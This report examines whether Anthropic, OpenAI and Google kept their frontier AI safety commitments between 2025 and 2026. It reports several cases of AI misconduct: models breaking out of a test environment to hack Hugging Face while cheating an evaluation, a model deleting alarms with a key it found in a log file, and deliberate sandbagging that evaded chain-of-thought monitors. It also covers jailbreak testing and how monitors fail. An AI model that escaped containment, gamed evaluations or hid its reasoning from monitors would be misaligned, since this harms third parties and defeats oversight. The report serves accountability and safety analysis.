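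Under ASL-2, Anthropic had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and had guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The new safeguards against misuse were mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block dangerous content as it appears. Slower and more powerful classifiers then searched past conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because an attacker who finds one doesn't need to find another for each step of making a weapon.

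Anthropic described the extra computing that the classifiers require as "moderate". The classifiers can also block legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin. The company therefore lets some users reach its models without them, so the safeguards depend on Anthropic's judgment about whom to exempt.

The verdict is "kept" because Anthropic took on real burdens to guard against a danger it had not confirmed, as its policy required. Outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, but they have to take the company's word for most of its security. Anthropic had also changed the security standard just before applying it, so whether it met the standard it first promised is a separate question.

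### OpenAI's first High rating

OpenAI followed two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having High capability in biology. That April, it had written that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of models that would be.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is close to Anthropic's threshold for weapons. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A High rating requires OpenAI to secure the model's weights and have safeguards against misuse in place before release.

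The main new safeguard was a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second model reasons about the content and determines whether the user may see it. This saves computing power because the second model, which needs more of it, runs on only a small share of the traffic.

OpenAI later treated the other GPT-5 models as High in biology too, although the test results were mixed. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from the following February, reports that every model tested scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, but above the median expert's 22.1% on questions about virology experiments. Neither result shows whether a novice could make a weapon, so OpenAI left the safeguards on. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model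 has reached a threshold, so declining to answer can't keep a model below it.

The verdict is "kept", with the same reservation about security.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking

In November 2025, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but it expected rapid progress to continue. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category. A High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

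OpenAI used three tests as an early warning, checking whether a model can find flaws, exploit them consistently, and carry out an attack from start to finish. A model has to pass all three before OpenAI considers it for a High rating, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to do so. It improved most on the third test, in which a model attacks a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's 8, though it needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass each one.

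In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms, so the system locked it out of its goal. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alarms, and finished the attack. OpenAI had not planned for this and fixed the mistake that allowed it.

These tests have no active defenders and less clutter than a real network, so OpenAI could not be certain that the model was High, but it wrote that it could not rule this out. Altman was less careful, and Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

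Irregular, an outside security company, found in its *Model Evaluation* that the model was "materially similar" to its predecessors. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios and tended to lose track of what it was doing between stages. OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a lower rating and avoid the new duties, and it deserves credit for not doing so.

OpenAI's framework calls for four things when a model is High in cybersecurity:

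- Security controls that protect the model
- Safeguards against misuse by customers
- Safeguards against misalignment, meaning against harmful actions by the model itself, when the company uses it on a large scale internally
- Help for people who defend computer systems

OpenAI offered defenders $10 million in credits and gave some open-source projects free use of an AI tool that finds flaws.

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were extensive, but testers found ways around them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, adapted the two-stage monitor from biology, and could send risky requests to a weaker model. People who often did advanced security work had to verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six complete ones. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a single prompt that produced forbidden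 answers to 78% of a set of questions, given up to 200 tries per question. OpenAI decided that these results did not justify delaying the release, since it could fix the known jailbreaks and suspend people who used new ones.

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a newsletter review, argues that to prevent serious incidents, OpenAI was relying on inconvenience and on most skilled hackers not cooperating with attackers. That seems right, but inconvenience can be useful. The framework calls for OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and lets the company decide how much is sufficient.

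The safeguards also flagged a lot of harmless work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged, but 75.9% of its flags were false alarms. The false alarm rate in ordinary use could be quite different, but a security engineer who tests her own company's servers all day will probably set the monitor off.

OpenAI has accepted more of this burden over time. In March, it extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By July, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol were blocking about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and users whose requests were blocked could easily retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor.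 At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million, less than the list price of the AI that two typical OpenAI researchers use in a year.

### Did OpenAI leave out a safeguard?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, and that this broke California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that the wording of its requirement was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work through a long series of actions without a person directing it.

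Nobody disputes that OpenAI lacked the safeguards, so whether it broke its promise depends on whether the promise applied. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that such monitoring was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it would have to show that the safeguards work.

OpenAI's table for the High cybersecurity threshold describes the harm in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The harm column includes the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in a passage about models that might get around OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use but does not mention autonomy.

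OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy because the safeguards are meant to prevent the harm listed in the neighboring column, and that harm requires autonomy. A model that loses track of its plan after a few steps is unlikely to escape from the company or sabotage its research, however good it is at hacking.

But the framework's wording supports the critics' reading. Elsewhere in it, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one of the arguments OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report. The company could therefore have written the report and argued there that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, though it would have had to support that argument with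 evidence.

An early reader had also understood the rule as the critics do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when the framework came out in April 2025, says that misalignment safeguards are "probably" among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating. The word "probably" gives OpenAI some support, since it shows that a careful reader with no stake in the dispute was uncertain. Gallagher reports, however, that by 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reached the same conclusion.

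OpenAI's case is weak even if its reading is right, because it had no good test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. Outside evidence was mixed. Irregular's results suggest that the model couldn't sustain a long attack, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours.

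OpenAI's two rulings also conflict. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. In the same system card, it wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. The two abilities are not identical, since OpenAI's definition of autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. Still, a company that can't rule out automated cyberattacks should find it hard to rule out autonomy. The newsletter review argues that OpenAI should have treated the model as autonomous until it could show otherwise, as it had done for hacking.

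It is less clear how much the missing safeguards mattered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted deceptively, but that it sometimes did worse on purpose in tests of its knowledge. Apollo also found that the model was better than human experts at sabotaging another model's training when told to, though the sabotage tasks were short and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide what it had done. These results suggest that a future model could endanger OpenAI, but not that the company was in immediate danger.

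The verdict on the High cybersecurity promise is "kept in part". OpenAI did most of what a High rating required, but the wording of the remaining duty fits the critics' reading better than OpenAI's narrower one. OpenAI published that reading on the day it released the model, when the duty was already due. If it had revised the framework a month earlier, the verdict for that part would have been "rewritten before it fell due". Anthropic handled a similar but smaller problem better in 2026. When readers pointed out unclear wording in its new policy, Anthropic corrected the policy's text and recorded the change.

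OpenAI might have had less trouble if it had disclosed less. It published both the High rating and the shortcomings of its monitoring, and critics used both against it. The newsletter review argues that OpenAI broke the law, but acknowledges that the law in this case punishes a company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had worked on their own for days. If so, OpenAI can no longer rely on its February argument for those models, because they would seem to have the autonomy that it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.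 OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models' rating and said it would publish a technical report after a review. The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had a model at the Critical threshold, a rating it had not given any model before GPT-6 Astra.

### Google's Deep Think update

In February 2026, Google was in a dispute over whether it had to retest a model. Its safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

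Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro since the update, which would mean that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one.

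Google's first reply was weak whichever model it was using. A rise in score from 31% to 85% is a material increase in performance by any ordinary standard, even if it comes entirely from giving the same model more time to think. The purpose of a new evaluation is to find out whether the model is also better at helping someone make a weapon, which a score on abstract puzzles doesn't show.

The second reply may be a complete answer. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate the update. But it had not shown anyone any such tests when it replied, so the verdict is "cannot be judged". Google could have settled this with a one-page addendum listing the tests, the model tested and the dates.

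### Who may use Mythos

Besides adding filters, Anthropic has restricted who can use a model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it announced one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

The biology safeguards appear to follow from Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it put filters on the public version of its model and exempted some users, and Fable and Mythos extend that arrangement. The hacking safeguards look more like a separate decision, because the thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered weapons of mass destruction and AI research, and a model could have become highly capable at hacking without reaching either one.

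Potential victims of cyberattacks benefit from the restriction whether or not a policy required it. But without such a requirement, outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to next time. If Anthropic opens its next Mythos model to everyone, critics may struggle to find a written promise about hacking that it has broken. OpenAI's critics could point to one in February because OpenAI had written a cybersecurity threshold in advance.

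### Acting without proof

| Promise | What the company did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 unless a model is well below the weapons threshold | Applied it to Claude Opus 4 | Kept |
| OpenAI: safeguards at High in biology | Applied them to ChatGPT Agent and later models | Kept |
| OpenAI: safeguards at High in cybersecurity | Applied most of them to GPT-5.3-Codex, but not those against misalignment | Kept in part |
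| Google: new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Said it had tested the new Deep Think | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic: restricted access to Mythos | Limited it to approved organizations | For hacking, apparently no promise to keep |

Anthropic never established that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, and OpenAI never established that GPT-5.3-Codex met its definition of High. If their promises had required safeguards only after such proof, both companies could have released these models without the new safeguards and kept their word. They could have gone on doing so for a long time, because testers have no safe way to prove that a model can help someone build a weapon.

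A promise to add safeguards when in doubt is easier to keep because the evidence testers get is enough to decide whether it applies. It also shifts the burden of proof inside the company. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached the threshold. If the company requires proof, the people who want safeguards will lose the argument. If doubt is enough, the people who want to skip safeguards have to show that the model is below the threshold, which they can't do when experts see a 20% chance that it isn't.

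This doesn't remove the temptation to find a model safe. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions because of it. But the pressure is weaker when the company can release the model either way. If the 20% turns out to be a false alarm, the company has used some computing power and inconvenienced some biologists.

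Halting development on the same evidence would be much more expensive. If a company stopped work every time it estimated a 20% chance that a model had reached a threshold, and its estimates were accurate, four out of five halts would be unnecessary, and its rivals would keep working during all of them.

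## When a threshold called for a halt: OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI began to suspect that a model called Astra could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Its Preparedness Framework placed such a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, where the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. This is the clearest test of a promise to stop, because the company itself ruled that the model had reached the threshold.

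### What OpenAI had promised

The framework in force dated from April 2025. In it, OpenAI defined a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it could do either of two things:

- Find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- Devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

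If a model reached either condition, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards good enough for the Critical level.

A company can specify a standard by writing it down, so on the word "specified" alone, OpenAI could resume work before it had built any safeguards. But elsewhere the framework also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, so OpenAI needed both a written standard before it resumed and adequate safeguards once it did. It had not promised never to release a Critical model, so releasing Astra did not in itself break the promise.

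In April 2025, OpenAI had no safeguards standard for the Critical threshold. Its appendix on safeguards gives examples only for the High threshold. The company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

OpenAI then had almost 16 months to update the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, in a document about its new legal duties, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. On August 18, with Astra already under suspicion, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI released the model two days later, apparently without the update it had expected to make first.

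### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI already had a serious safety problem before it suspected Astra. On July 21, it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and testing resources. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Astra was not involved.

Several outside experts argued within days that OpenAI must already have a Critical model. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the model did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he also pointed out OpenAI's best defense, which is that the condition about unknown flaws covers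 "all severity levels" and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

That defense does not apply to the condition about new attack strategies, which doesn't mention severity. To apply that condition, outsiders would need to know whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, whether the strategy was new, and what instructions the models had. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that, as of August 18, OpenAI still hadn't published its technical report on the incident and the public didn't know what OpenAI had asked the models to do.

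OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but its August and September announcements gave no rating for the unreleased model, which worried the critics most. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given the unreleased model that rating. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model. Deactivation is a complete halt, so OpenAI may have done what it promised even if the model was Critical. But outsiders have neither a rating for the model nor the evidence to determine one, so the verdict for the July models is "cannot be judged".

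The incident also shows why OpenAI needed a threshold that applies during development. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company had turned off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol was less dangerous than the version inside the company, and a rule that applied only to releases would have missed the problem.

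### What OpenAI paused, and why

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | The incident |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | The threshold |
| August 18 | Still had its largest planned training run on hold | Both |
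| August 28 | Restarted that run | New requirements in place |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted | Safeguards judged sufficient |

Steps that OpenAI took because of the incident can easily be mistaken for effects of the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, named both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

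The two-week pause, however, seems to have been a response to the incident. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. It has not given exact dates, but if the pause had begun by the time OpenAI disclosed the breach, it would have ended around August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6. At a security conference that week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

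The threshold had more to do with OpenAI's next steps. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the company's stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the finding was still preliminary and that OpenAI had not formally classified the model as Critical.

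The pause was selective from the start. On August 18, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements and could go ahead, while "a significant number" of other workloads waited to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until August 28. Even then, the company kept some smaller experimental runs paused.

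An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because everything stopped after the Hugging Face breach and the company then took extra time on safety. By August 10, OpenAI had said that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

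OpenAI's best-known result is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The score is weaker evidence of Astra's ability because the model may have seen some of these flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that instead.

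OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that it could not have memorized, because nobody had reported them.

The best evidence comes from tests on complete products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and asked it to find a way in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realized this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control.

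Even so, OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The outside testers at Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but they saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra failed all seven of their hardest challenges.

OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the rating was less of a burden on the company on September 1 than it would have been on August 7, because by September OpenAI had already restarted its largest run and was two days from releasing the model.

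### The safeguards and their weaknesses

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers, people using Astra to attack others and Astra attacking someone on its own initiative.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests to guard against misuse. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreak prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer from Astra, and a more than 99% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol.

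Refusals are only one layer of OpenAI's safeguards. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that worked against all the layers together, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, and the company added defenses against them.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers that included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. Other defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue program. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests under the standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

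This caution also hinders defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July attack, the models refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model.

OpenAI relied on better training and on monitoring to guard against Astra acting on its own. The training seems to have helped. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A week after the release, however, OpenAI added a warning to its report that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

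The monitoring is less reassuring, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI disclosed this prominently, in its short *Safety overview* (2026) as well as the full system card.

In one test, OpenAI told each model to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, without getting caught. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging on questions about dangerous knowledge, but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In another test, merely telling Astra about the monitor led it to write down less of its reasoning, and sometimes none.

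Astra also needs to write out less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could do this only for problems that take a person less than 4 minutes. The Institute ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while carrying out longer tasks.

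Monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning did better, catching every attack in the test where OpenAI had told Astra about the monitor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These results make an undetected cyberattack less likely, because an attack involves actions that a monitor can see. Sandbagging is harder to catch because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other. Sandbagging could also lead OpenAI to underrate a later model and never apply the safeguards it needs.

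Speed is another limitation. Under the August procedures, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff were then supposed to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Astra needed much longer than an hour to find and exploit a new flaw, but a model that already had a working attack could do a lot of damage in an hour.

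### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its promise if it did any development work on Astra after August 7, unless a Critical standard already existed. It did continue some of that work, including some training, and its own account suggests that the standard was unfinished at the time. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that in the weeks since the incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. On September 1, it wrote that it had held back its larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment. If OpenAI was still deciding how high those bars should be, it had not finished specifying what Critical required.

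On August 7, OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out Critical, so it could reply that its promise did not yet apply, because the promise covers a model that *reaches* Critical. But six months earlier, the company had treated the same doubt as enough for a High rating. Its framework also requires additional safeguards during development for a model "forecasted to reach" Critical. And if only a formal rating triggered the halt, OpenAI could avoid ever stopping by postponing the rating until the standard was ready. This is a practical concern because the company restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed the rating.

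On a more lenient reading, OpenAI met its obligation by specifying the safeguards it required. Its August 7 announcement lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection and encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of all Astra agents. Only work that met these requirements could continue. The framework partly supports this approach, since OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

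A selective pause also makes sense as policy. If OpenAI had stopped all work on Astra, it could not have found out whether the model was Critical or trained it to behave better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do, and it needed to run Astra for that. This argument is strong for evaluations and alignment work but weaker for training that makes a model more capable. OpenAI has not published a list of the Astra training that continued.

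The lenient reading also requires the August 7 list to count as a standard. "Restricted network access" names a kind of safeguard, but an engineer could not use the phrase to tell whether a particular system was restricted enough. A usable standard might require monitors to catch 99 out of 100 escape attempts by a model that OpenAI had trained to evade them. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified this weakness in April 2025, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

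OpenAI published more detail over time, much of it after the release. On November 18, it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. An outsider could check requirements like these, and it would have been useful to have them in August.

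Everyone who ruled that the safeguards were good enough worked for OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the release and the company's leaders decided, using an internal report that the public has seen in summary. When OpenAI announced the August 28 restart, it did not say who had made the decision. Outside testers contributed evidence, but none had the authority to decide whether OpenAI had met its standard.

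Accounts also differ on how much internal expertise OpenAI had left. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

The verdict on the promise to halt is "kept in part". OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra, delayed the release, and told the public about its suspicion a day after forming it. It also accepted new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But it had promised to halt development, and it continued some development while apparently still working out what the Critical level required. The verdict would change to "kept" if OpenAI published a dated document showing that it had completed a Critical standard by August 7.

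OpenAI's other duty was to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and at release. Whether it met this duty cannot be judged, because OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. Even an outsider with the full internal report would have no agreed standard to compare it with. Astra could still be safe enough in practice, and the tests of its behavior are encouraging.

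## Promises rewritten before they fell due

When Astra reached its threshold in August 2026, OpenAI's promise to halt was still in force. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause more than five months earlier. The company says it had never built a model that required a pause, so this report classes the promise as "rewritten before it fell due". Dropping a promise early is less embarrassing for a company than breaking it, because outsiders have no violation to point to. But some promises should be dropped, and Anthropic had serious reasons for dropping this one.

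### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could build stronger models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

Anthropic also said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable.

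In the same document, Anthropic wrote that the policy would evolve, and set out a procedure for changing it. Anthropic's board could therefore end the promise whenever it wanted.

### Looser wording in 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic dropped most of its fixed numbers, including the sixfold safety margin, arguing that the science of testing was not mature enough to justify them. It would now have to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This is arguably stricter, because the company could no longer rely on a model passing a test written a year earlier, but it is also much harder for outsiders to check.

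Anthropic published a list of its own lapses at the same time. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It thought the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the deadline to six months. The extension may well have been sensible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement after missing it.

Anthropic also broadened the exit clause. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

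In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. By then it had named some higher thresholds, but Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the matching ASL-4 safeguards. Without that definition, it was unclear exactly what Anthropic had to finish before it could end a pause at that level.

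The most questionable of the early changes came on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, a highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could now meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal a model's weights. On its updates page, the company called this a "minor revision, amending a footnote".

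Anthropic justified the change by saying that it was mainly worried about large numbers of novices getting help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak than from stolen weights. It also thought that too few employees were capable of the theft to affect the risk much. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered.

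Holden Karnofsky's later account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) makes the timing look worse. He recalls that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights even from sophisticated employees with authorized access to them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without some of the security measures it had worked hardest on. Version 2.2 of the policy adopted the lower bar.

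The stricter security standard narrowly counts as "rewritten before it fell due". Anthropic must have been well into testing Opus 4 by May 14. If its testers had already reported that they could not rule out the weapons threshold, the old standard had fallen due, and the verdict would be "reached and not acted on". Anthropic could settle this by publishing the date of that report. The company was already facing accusations of backsliding that spring. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, still acknowledged that Anthropic had mostly avoided scandal.

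### What replaced the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, in which it separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. Five things took the place of the pause:

- *Recommendations for the whole industry.* At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most capable models, this would probably require security good enough to stop governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On its own, it promised to keep its weapons safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.
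- *A Frontier Safety Roadmap.* Anthropic publishes goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grades its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.
- *Risk Reports.* In these regular reports, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, its board must approve the report. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.
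- *Outside review.* Independent reviewers read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic has to arrange this only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one at the AI research threshold, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions.
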